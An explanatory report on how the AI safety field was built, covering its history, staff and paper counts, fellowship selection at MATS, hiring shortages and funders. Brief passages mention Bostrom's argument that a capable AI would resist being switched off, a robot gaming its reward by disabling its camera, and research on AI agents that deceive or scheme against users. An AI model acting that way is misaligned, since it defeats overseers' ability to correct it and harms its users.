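# AI safety field-building: what worked, what failed, and what aviation, nuclear power and medicine can teach it

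## What field-building is and how AI safety became a field

Field-building is deliberate work to enlarge and shape a research or professional community, rather than to do its research. Field-builders write courses, run training programmes, award grants, organise conferences and introduce newcomers to employers. In the 1930s, for example, the Rockefeller Foundation paid physicists and chemists to work on biological problems, and one of its directors named the resulting subject molecular biology.

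AI safety is a recent example of field-building. It covers research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Twenty years ago, a handful of people worked on it, most of them at two small institutes. By 2025, more than a thousand people worked on it full time, and several governments ran institutes for it. In 2026, about one in twelve papers at two of the leading machine-learning conferences dealt with AI safety.

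### The terms

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a simple definition: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They think many researchers would probably accept this, but that the community often talks and acts otherwise. It tends to reserve the label for catastrophic risks from future systems, or to treat the subject as a branch of safety engineering, and it leaves work on algorithmic bias, privacy and misinformation at the margin. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the broad definition to prevail because a discipline's boundary affects who collaborates with whom, which researchers count as experts and whom politicians consult. So far, the field's main funders and the people who count its staff have mostly used the narrower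 definition, so figures for the field's size leave out a large body of work that the broad definition would include.

Capabilities work makes AI systems more able, as opposed to safer, but the two are not always easy to separate. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017 to give an AI system goals that nobody could write down as a formula. It later played a large part in making chatbots useful enough to sell. A keyword search of preprints finds 25 on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. By then it was ordinary engineering practice, and few of its users would have called it safety research.

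Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide whether an organisation puts safety first when that means giving something else up. The phrase spread through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, whose safety advisory group used it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In 1991 the group defined it as the attitudes, in an organisation and in its individual staff, that make safety the top priority and give it the attention it deserves. Other hazardous industries took it up later. Safety culture and field-building are separate achievements. A country could have excellent university departments of reactor physics and still run its reactors badly, and a large and able community of AI safety researchers does not by itself make any company cautious.

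A field of this sort must bring in people, pay them, judge their work, and get the results used. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a good picture of how field-builders spend their time. It lists fellowships (funded programmes in which newcomers do supervised AI safety work), career guidance, workshops, university groups, shared offices, podcasts and other public communication, and grantmaking. Nearly all of these activities help bring in people or pay them. Grantmakers do judge work when they choose what to fund, and some fellowships place people in government, but the list includes no journals, professional standards or inspectorates.

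### From 2000 to 2023

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build an advanced AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a system would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to working out how to make one safe. It created the first paid jobs in AI safety, at a time when no computer science department would have offered any. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied AI among other threats to humanity's long-term future. His institute brought the subject Oxford's prestige and academic philosophy's ways of arguing.

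LessWrong, an internet forum that Yudkowsky launched in 2009, did two of the four jobs cheaply and rather informally. It recruited people who came for essays on reasoning and stayed for the arguments about AI, and it let readers judge work by voting on posts and criticizing them in the comments. Its readership overlapped heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available and that later supplied much of the field's early funding and staff. But judgments made on LessWrong carried little weight with people who did not read it.

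Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a wider audience. It mainly argues that gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching it off would probably help a system far more capable than humans achieve its final goal, whatever that goal was, so the system could cause harm even if its designers intended none. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity, brought academic and industrial AI researchers together with people sympathetic to the book at a conference in Puerto Rico. The meeting led to an open letter supporting research on safe AI and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, which the institute used to fund several dozen research projects, mostly at universities.

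These researchers still lacked problems they could work on with the tools they had. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, supplied five. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or switch off its own camera if its reward depends on seeing no mess. The paper suggested experiments on existing systems for each problem, so a doctoral student could work on one and submit the results to a conference without first accepting any of Bostrom's claims about superintelligence. Some of the field's work was therefore judged through ordinary scientific review instead of on the forum. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda.

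Large grants began at about the same time, and at first they came overwhelmingly from one foundation, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). In 2016 it gave $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, which was about two thirds of its spending on technical AI safety that year. In 2019 it gave $55 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new policy institute at Georgetown University. People could now plan careers in AI safety, but those careers depended on continued funding from one donor.

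Until 2021, newcomers mostly found their own way into the field. The training programmes of 2021 and 2022 gave them an established route. BlueDot Impact, which started in 2021, teaches introductory courses online to thousands of people. MATS began as a part-time project of some Stanford students and is now among the best-known AI safety fellowships. It pairs newcomers with established researchers for a few months of supervised work.

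OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That same month, the field lost a major new donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Over the following year, the field's concerns reached governments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the subject. In November 2023, around a summit at Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States announced state institutes to test advanced models. These were the first public bodies set up to use the field's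 research, and they came eight years after its first large donation.

The two oldest institutes had little part in what came next. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, and MIRI dropped most of its technical research that year to focus on communications and policy.

### Counting people

80,000 Hours estimates that the field grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, based on counts by Benjamin Todd and Stephen McAleese. McAleese's first count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), was about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each equal to one person's full working time) in technical research and 100 in policy and other non-technical work. His September 2025 update gives about 600 and 500, or 1,100 in total.

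Both counts go organisation by organisation. For the second, McAleese looked for organisations he judged to be working on AI safety, partly with an AI search tool, and found 70 technical and 45 non-technical ones. He then went through their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications and made what he calls an intuitive guess at how many people at each worked on AI safety.

The method misses people who work on AI safety at organisations that don't publicly say they do such work. A researcher at the Berkeley centre raised this as soon as the figures appeared, saying that many academics do little else but belong to no AI safety organisation. The list also left out several Chinese institutes, including one with "AI safety" in its web address, and gave the Berkeley centre 10 technical staff when it had about 18. Another critic noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years,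 and inferred that the current total might be too low by half or more.

Other errors inflate the count. The list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. For the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, the 2022 count included 5 of the 21 research fellows, a cautious estimate because many of them worked elsewhere. The 2025 count includes 25 people, though a member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on anything relevant. About 20 of the people the field seems to have gained in those three years therefore come from a change in how the centre was counted.

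The growth rate is even less certain. McAleese fitted a curve to the technical figures and got 21 per cent a year, but the curve assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for instance, is listed with 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010, when the company had barely started. The curve therefore includes growth from new organisations but not from hiring at existing ones. Under the same assumption, the 2025 list implies about 400 technical people in 2022, while the count made at the time had 300, so part of the apparent doubling since then is due to the list being longer.

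The order of magnitude survives these corrections, as does some of what the list shows about the field's composition. About 240 of the 620 technical posts the list shows as active in 2025 are at organisations founded in 2023 or later. The British and American state institutes and the European Union's AI Office, none of which existed before 2023, together account for roughly 135 of the 1,100, or one in eight.

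Nobody appears to have published a full count for 2026, but a newer partial count exists. For *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, the London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373, out of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000. McAleese's list has about 105 people at the first three companies and does not include xAI. The counts differ partly because Glass.ai also included security staff, people who protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low. Anthropic said that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company was a material understatement because safety work runs through all its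 main teams. None of the companies gave its own figure, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

BlueDot's record also suggests an undercount. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. If the field had only 1,100 members, one small organisation would have taught almost all of them, which is hard to believe. Either the field is a good deal larger or BlueDot defines AI safety jobs more broadly than McAleese does, and quite possibly both.

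Demand for AI safety staff is still rising. LinkedIn reported in October 2026 that hiring demand for AI safety roles had grown by 91 per cent in a year, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo. LinkedIn's category is broad and includes people who add safeguards to commercial products. Capabilities work is growing too. OpenAI alone went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and 80,000 Hours concedes that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both staff and money.

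### Counting papers

Counting papers instead avoids the problem of deciding which organisations belong. In 2026 a small volunteer project used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts. Fairness and ethics formed one class and truthfulness and reliability another, so "safety" here has roughly the narrow sense. The model put 2,328 papers in the safety class.

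| Year | Safety papers as a share of all | Number of safety papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share is a better measure of growth than the number of papers, because the conferences themselves more than quadrupled in size. It rose about twenty-five-fold in seven years. The model that classified the papers saw only their abstracts, so it will have accepted some that mention safety to please reviewers, and the border with neighbouring topics such as hallucination is blurred. Much of the field's output also appears outside conferences, as preprints, company reports and forum posts. These problems could shift the share in any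 one year by a fair amount, but they are unlikely to have produced a rise this large, although authors may well have become more willing to use the word "safety".

The project then searched the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of known AI safety organisations, training programmes and funders, either in the authors' affiliations or in the acknowledgements. It found a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could obtain, or 16 per cent. The project estimates that the search misses about a tenth of links, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure to 17 or 18 per cent. The number of papers in which it found no link rose from 4 in 2019 to 804 in 2026.

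### Who built the field

80,000 Hours argues that AI safety would have grown much less without active field-building, even with the surge of interest that language models brought. Its main evidence is a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field. Over 60 per cent of them named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path. Both organisations have a stake in this conclusion, since 80,000 Hours does field-building and Coefficient Giving funds it. People are also poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. Still, 60 per cent is a high figure, and it fits the field's history, since the institutes, the early grants and the training programmes were all deliberate projects.

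The conference data differ from the survey mainly because they cover different people. A funder that surveys "the field" will mostly reach people at organisations it knows, and these are the people McAleese counted. Between 2022 and 2025 that count rose less than threefold, while the number of safety papers rose fifteenfold. Most of the additional papers came from university and company researchers with no visible tie to the field's own institutions.

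Some of these researchers might have taken up AI safety without any field-building. The share of safety papers changed slowly until 2023 and then almost tripled in a year, which suggests that ChatGPT contributed more to the increase than any course or grant. Once language models were widely used, their failures were an obvious research topic, and anyone with a modest budget could study them. But the public statements of 2023 came in the same months, and the first graduates of the training programmes were starting to publish, so it is impossible to separate the causes by timing alone. A search of acknowledgements also misses intellectual debts. An author who works on a problem that "Concrete Problems" made respectable owes something to the field-builders, even if none of them funded the work.

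Deliberate field-building probably deserves most of the credit for AI safety's specialised organisations, their staff and the original list of problems, while the arrival of capable language models probably deserves most of the credit for the large volume of research since 2023. If so, recruitment, on which field-builders have spent the most effort, now depends on them least, at least for research of the kind that conferences publish. The people who compiled the conference data similarly conclude that further effort should go into improving the quality and relevance of interested researchers' existing work more than into increasing the number of researchers.

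## How people are recruited, trained and placed

Newcomers to AI safety usually start in a university reading group or an online course. They may then attend a bootcamp, which teaches technical skills in a few weeks, and after that a fellowship. Next they look for a job at a research organisation, an AI company or a government institute. Separate charities built the parts of this route, several with grants from Coefficient Giving, and nobody designed it as a whole. Many people skip or repeat a stage.

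### Before the fellowship

University groups reach many students at very little cost, because students run them. Kairos, a charity that advises and funds the groups, had only three employees until spring 2026, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of what the field has published about its hiring. BlueDot Impact's online courses reach people who have no such group nearby. Figures from 80,000 Hours imply that about one in seven BlueDot participants ended up in the field. That is a good result for an introductory course, but people who sign up are already curious about the subject, and some would have entered the field without the course.

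ARENA, a bootcamp in London, teaches the machine-learning engineering that most technical safety research requires. SPAR, which Kairos runs, pairs newcomers with mentors for part-time remote projects. It pays no stipend and provides no housing, so it can expand more easily than a residential programme. In one round in 2025 it took about 300 people, roughly three times as many as MATS.

Few people seem to take every step in order. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine of the more advanced fellowships. Only 12.4 per cent had done another AI safety fellowship beforehand, and 11.1 per cent did one afterwards. Among 218 MATS profiles, he found 13 people who had moved between MATS and SPAR and 7 between MATS and ARENA. He infers that fellowships mostly recruit from outside the fellowship circuit. The true overlap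 is probably larger because, as Clay acknowledges, people tend to leave less selective programmes off their profiles. Not everyone moves from a less famous programme to a more famous one. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) includes a researcher with a doctorate who had already completed MATS and LASR, another technical fellowship.

### How MATS chooses mentors and fellows

MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, is the best case to examine closely because it has published detailed data on its own selection. In summer 2026 the programme ran for twelve weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, and offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals, a research manager and $12,000 for computing. About three quarters of fellows continue into a paid extension of six to twelve months. MATS began running three cohorts a year in 2026 and raised the stipend to $19,200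 for winter 2027.

MATS's staff do not claim expertise in every branch of AI safety, so they delegate most of the judgement through what they call a "chain of trust". Advisers choose the mentors, mentors choose the fellows, and fellows often choose their own projects. According to MATS, 87 researchers applied to be mentors for winter 2024–25 and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when the programme had room for 80. The staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and got 12, who came from research charities, company safety teams, policy institutes and grantmakers. The advisers rated prospective mentors in their own areas out of ten, and the typical applicant received four ratings. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more and took some of those between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. Applicants who worked on testing models or on overseeing and controlling them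 did well, while those who worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, did comparatively badly.

Twelve people therefore had a large say in what a whole cohort worked on, and MATS did not name them. One reader of its account objected that outsiders could not trust the process without names, because descriptions such as "works for a grantmaker" were too vague. MATS suspected its advisers of lingering biases and took some applicants from the middle band for that reason. Even so, a researcher whose approach none of the twelve found promising would have struggled to get in. Competition has since become fiercer, with MATS accepting every prospective mentor in summer 2022 and 27 per cent of them for winter 2026.

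Fellowship applicants are much less likely to be accepted. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025 (about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage). For summer 2026 it replaced separate reviews by each mentor with a central review, and *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (MATS, 2026) gives the results.

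| Stage, summer 2026 | Applicants | Share of all who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did much of the early sorting. It screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum and then graded the rest against written criteria. For the track in experimental research, by far the largest, MATS combined the grades as follows:

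score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering makes up half of the technical grade, software engineering 30 per cent and mathematics 20 per cent. MATS also multiplies the research grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience bears directly on the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it is distant. Someone from a distant field can so lose up to a fifth of the maximum score. That is a stiff penalty for a programme that says, in its call for winter 2027 applicants, that it is looking for talent that traditional routes overlook (MATS, 2026). The use of a language model is also unusual, if Zurek's informants are typical. They told her that people who run fellowships are mostly very sceptical of letting AI review CVs, except perhaps to reject the most obvious mismatches.

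Applying takes a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences* (yeedrag, 2025) records 22 hours spent on a MATS application that reached one work test and ended without an offer: 4 hours on the general form, 13 on forms for particular mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on the work test. MATS told applicants for the following round to allow one or two hours for the general form. If yeedrag's 13 hours were typical of the 804 people who reached the mentors in summer 2026, and every applicant spent between one and four hours on the general form, applicants for that cohort spent about 13,000 to 19,000 hours, or seven to ten working years, before any tests or interviews. Some of that work was useful for other applications, since fellowships ask similar questions, and yeedrag recommends reusing the answers.

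### How well the selection works

In a review of five cohorts, MATS (2026) tested whether its central score identified the applicants mentors wanted. When one applicant ranked by at least one mentor is compared with one ranked by none, both chosen at random, the ranked applicant has the higher score 82 per cent of the time. This figure is inflated because applicants below a cut-off score never reached the mentors and so could not be ranked. Among those who did reach the mentors, the figure is 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

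Predicting who will do good work once admitted is much harder. Over three successive cohorts, applicants with high marks in a standard coding test from the firm CodeSignal were more likely to get in, but their marks had almost no relation to the ratings mentors later gave them. All the information in the applications accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. MATS concludes that selection from applications is "fundamentally noisy" and recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight.

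The evidence for that advice is incomplete because mentors rate only the people who got in, so the correlation leaves out everyone the test helped to exclude. Height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, although it has a great deal to do with who becomes a professional. A coding test could similarly screen out weak programmers without helping to rank strong ones. MATS has kept a coding assessment of three to five hours for the experimental track in winter 2027.

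People in the field also disagree about whether fiercer competition has produced better fellows. One critic, who hires for another organisation in the field, thinks the typical fellow has got steadily worse, and claims that by the end of a recent cohort half of them could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, disputes this, saying that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores have all risen. But in MATS's later analysis, the average rating did not rise, at least for recent cohorts, staying between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. Mentors may have raised their expectations, so flat ratings could hide an improvement. But the two sides mostly want different people. MATS's mentors increasingly ask for fellows who can carry out machine-learning experiments well, and Kidd is content with that, while the critic would rather have people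 who care about the danger and think about strategy.

### Where the fellows go

In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS reported that it had 446 past fellows and that about 80 per cent of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. About 10 per cent had co-founded organisations or companies in the field. According to Zurek, the 80 per cent refers to people who took part before 2025. By autumn 2026, MATS reported on its website that the share was 75 per cent among everyone who took part before 2026. The newer figure includes people who had finished only months earlier, so the drop does not necessarily mean that jobs have become harder to find.

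Clay's dataset gives about 80 per cent across all nine fellowships, but he describes the result as directional. He produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. The dataset includes people who were still on a fellowship and leaves out anyone who never listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who left the field are probably more likely not to have listed it. He put about 30 of the 647 at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Zurek doubts that fellowships as a whole exceed 80 per cent and expects short or remote ones to do worse. MATS's own figure is more reliable than Clay's, but MATS is one of the most selective programmes in the field.

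MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 responses, though MATS (2026) warns that most came from people who had stayed engaged and done well. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Skill was the most common single answer, but the three answers about contacts and reputation got 75 mentions in total. This matters for judging the programme's effect, because a fellow who learns to do better research adds to what the field can do, while one who gains a better CV may only get a post that another capable applicant would have filled. In that case, the field benefits only to the extent that the employer has made a better choice.

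### Whether the programmes cause careers

A fellowship can have high retention and almost no effect. If it admits only people who are already determined to work on AI safety and good enough to get hired, most of its alumni will work on AI safety whatever it teaches them. Evaluations should therefore measure the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme.

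80,000 Hours takes its survey evidence from Coefficient Giving, which in 2023 asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on catastrophic risks to list the four most important influences on their careers. People answered in their own words, so they could write "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". The 60 per cent who credited field-building had each listed at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's own field-building team was funding. University groups came first with 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20 and the effective altruism movement's conferences with 12. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing got 11. Only six people named MATS and five named BlueDot's online course. Both programmes were new at the time, so the low counts don't show that they were ineffective. The survey is evidence for student groups and careers advice, but it provides little evidence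 about the fellowships that now dominate training.

The sample is the main weakness. Coefficient Giving looked for people who had stayed in the field or seemed promising, so it missed students who attended a group for a term and lost interest, or who applied to six fellowships and gave up. Self-reports are also biased, because people recall a memorable retreat more easily than years of gradually growing interest. Above all, there was no control group of similar students at universities without a group, so nobody can say how many of the 82 people who named a university group would have reached the same job without it.

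Marius Hobbhahn's career shows how hard it is to divide up the credit. He runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and has said that it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". But he had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015, had studied machine learning in order to work on safety, and was already doing safety research on a grant before he joined MATS in 2023. MATS may well deserve credit for the company, but it can't take much credit for his interest in AI safety.

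MATS already has the data for a better test. In summer 2026 it made 126 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. Since selection is so noisy, many people on that list must closely resemble those who got in, so comparing the two groups' jobs two years later would give a rough estimate of the effect of a place at MATS. One cohort would reveal only a large difference, of around 20 percentage points, so MATS would need to pool several to detect a smaller one. Some people on the waiting list will join other fellowships, so the comparison would measure MATS against the next best option, which is more useful to an applicant or funder choosing between programmes than a comparison with no fellowship at all.

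### The multiplier argument

Field-builders often justify their work with what they call the multiplier argument. A researcher can spend a month on research, or spend it persuading an equally able friend to take up AI safety for life. If the friend agrees, the researcher has nearly doubled the effect of her career for the price of a month. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it relies on several assumptions that a formula makes visible. Let *D* be the value of the research she would do in a whole career and *f* the fraction of her career that she gives up to recruit *n* people. Let *c* be the counterfactual share, the proportion of recruits who would not have entered the field without her. Let *p* be the proportion of those who find work that would otherwise have gone undone, and *q* the value of such a recruit's career compared with her own. Her total effect is then

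*D* × (1 − *f* + *n* × *c* × *p* × *q*)

With one friend, a negligible *f*, and *c*, *p* and *q* all equal to 1, the result is 2*D*, the doubling claimed in the argument. In general, recruiting increases the good she does only if *n* × *c* × *p* × *q* is larger than *f*.

Suppose she gives up a tenth of her career and brings in ten people whose careers are each worth 0.8 times hers. If a fifth of them would not have come otherwise and half of those find useful work, the recruits add 0.8*D* while she gives up 0.1*D*, so she should clearly do it. If only one in twenty would not have come otherwise and a fifth of those find useful work, the recruits add 0.08*D*, which is less than she gave up. Both sets of numbers are invented, but neither is absurd, and no published survey can rule out either. Recruiting is harder to justify for someone who gives up research altogether, since *f* is then 1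 and the recruits must replace a whole career.

The formula also leaves out supervision. Every junior recruit takes up some of a senior researcher's time, and in a field with few senior researchers, the research lost can exceed what the recruit contributes in the first year or two. The argument also can't be good advice for everyone at once, because recruiting helps only if enough recruits eventually stop recruiting and do the work themselves.

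In the early years of the field, *c* was probably high, because there were few other ways to hear about AI safety or get paid to work on it. AI safety has been in the news constantly since ChatGPT came out, and *c* has presumably fallen for anyone who reads newspapers. Whether *p* has fallen too depends on the number of jobs.

### More fellows than openings

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimated that non-technical posts were growing by about 30 per cent a year and technical posts by 21 per cent. At those rates, his figure of 1,100 posts would grow by roughly 275 a year, 125 of them technical and 150 non-technical. Zurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, which would be seven to nine for every new post.

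Both sides of the comparison are rough. McAleese's list may miss as many people as it includes, and the figure for openings excludes vacancies created when people leave. Zurek's total comes from research she had not yet published, and it counts completed fellowships rather than people, so anyone who completes two in a year is counted twice. To reach 2,000, it probably includes part-time programmes such as SPAR, whose participants are often students who do not need a job yet. The table shows how much the gap narrows under more generous assumptions, using illustrative rates of replacement hiring and repeat fellowships.

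| Assumptions | Openings a year | People finishing fellowships | People per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 posts, growing by a quarter | 275 | 2,000–2,500 | 7–9 |
| Twice as many posts, same growth | 550 | 2,000–2,500 | about 4 |
| As above, but a tenth of staff replaced each year and a quarter of fellowships done by repeaters | 770 | 1,500–1,900 | about 2 |

The number of openings would come close to the number of fellows only if the larger field were also growing by about 50 per cent a year. Many openings also go to people who never did a fellowship, such as experienced engineers who transfer within an AI company. There therefore seems to be a surplus of fellows, though a ratio of nine to one is probably much too high.

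The retention figures of 75 and 80 per cent describe people who were looking for work when far fewer others were. If 80 per cent of the people who finish in 2026 stayed in the field, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year, more than McAleese's entire count. Either the field is far larger than anyone has managed to list, or many of those people will be on further fellowships, short grants and doctorates, or the proportion who stay is about to fall.

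### Too many juniors, too few seniors

Employers nevertheless complain that they cannot find staff. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and their answers explain how this shortage can coexist with a surplus of candidates. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so even an organisation with money to spend cannot take on many of them. It hires people who need little supervision, preferably those a trusted colleague has already worked with, because a bad hire would take up time that nobody can spare. Juniors then struggle to get the supervised experience that would make them senior. However, some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people but were held back by their own rules on staff numbers.

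Research managers are especially scarce. At MATS they guide and coordinate fellows' work while the researchers concentrate on research, and Zurek points out that a good manager need not be an outstanding researcher. Operations staff, who handle contracts, recruitment and pay, are also scarce, and an organisation without an experienced head of operations may be unable to grow. Zurek found that employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the cause, but most candidates have only one of the two. Fellowships do little to help, because they select for research ability. Zurek also suspects a shortage of founders but found no solid data. She guesses that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most.

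Part of the shortage may come from how employers search for candidates. Zurek writes that there are hardly any pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. One reader answered that environmental, labour, religious and public-health movements have employed tens of thousands of such people for decades. She replied that she meant groups a recruiter could easily approach. Experienced professionals are trying to get in. One employer received 670 applications for a single special projects post, and one senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some people who hire for technical teams defend their caution by arguing that they can teach a researcher to manage but can't teach a manager enough about the research to set sensible priorities. This argument is reasonable for research managers but much weaker for finance, events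 or communications, where the work differs less from one field to another.

AI tools are making the imbalance worse. Teichman's interviewees reported that experienced engineers get far more out of AI coding agents than juniors do, because they notice when the agent has designed something badly and tell it what to fix. Juniors often accept the output unchanged, and someone else has to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. In 2024, MATS's *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* sorted researchers into "Iterators", who run experiments within an established line of research, "Connectors", who open up new lines, and "Amplifiers", who manage and communicate. Iterators were in demand almost everywhere then and still were in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable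 within two years as AI takes over routine experiments.

These are forecasts by a small group of employers, and MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 report had held up. If they are right, the field has spent several years building programmes to train the kind of researcher it will soon need least. Employers who stop hiring junior researchers would also cut off their own supply of senior ones a few years later.

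### Proposed remedies

Most of the proposals would improve how candidates are sorted. Employers asked MATS for standard written evaluations from mentors, covering qualities such as independence and research judgement, because ordinary academic references are favourable about everyone. Some wanted longer trials, since three months may not distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people but leave no time for serious research. Zurek suggests that programmes could share the names of applicants who nearly got in, or admit them straight to the interview stage elsewhere. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers template letters that direct people to other opportunities. These measures are cheap and would spare applicants some wasted effort. They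 would not create any posts, and when supervision limits hiring, better sorting mainly changes which juniors get hired.

Other proposals are meant to prepare fellows better for their jobs. Employers suggested that technical fellows practise on large shared codebases like those AI companies use, and that policy fellows work in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks to learn how decisions get made. If this training worked, new staff would need less supervision, so each senior researcher could take on more of them.

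The number of posts is most likely to grow if the field produces more managers and founders. Zurek argues that further training programmes would still be worthwhile if they recruited more senior people or prepared them for the roles that employers cannot fill. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. However, expanding training programmes also increases the demand for experienced managers, whom they need as much as research organisations do. In August 2026 MATS advertised for someone to help double its team by filling more than 40 posts a year (*Recruiting Lead*, 2026).

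## Who pays for AI safety work

Most of the organisations that train AI safety researchers, and many that employ them, are charities that sell nothing and depend on grants. Most of the grant money comes from a small number of people who made fortunes in technology.

### How the money reaches the field

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, mainly distributes the wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Its staff usually look for projects instead of waiting for applications. Donor advisers such as Longview Philanthropy do similar work for other rich people. They design a client's giving strategy and recommend grants, but the client decides.

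Small projects more often apply to a fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, closed its 2026 rounds between April and July and planned to announce its recommendations between September and November. Manifund works in public and is much faster. It relies on individual "regrantors", who can each approve a grant on their own judgement, sometimes within days.

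Governments pay mainly by employing people at their own institutes. AI companies pay their own safety staff but have given far less to outside researchers. Their main joint effort is the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with just over $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and from Jaan Tallinn and several foundations. In its second round, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grant went to Apollo Research for work on detecting AI agents that scheme against their users.

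The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so the companies' own association now manages money meant for independent research on their products.

### How much each funder gives

The table lists the main philanthropic funders, with estimates from mid-2026. It leaves out government budgets and the companies' spending on their own staff.

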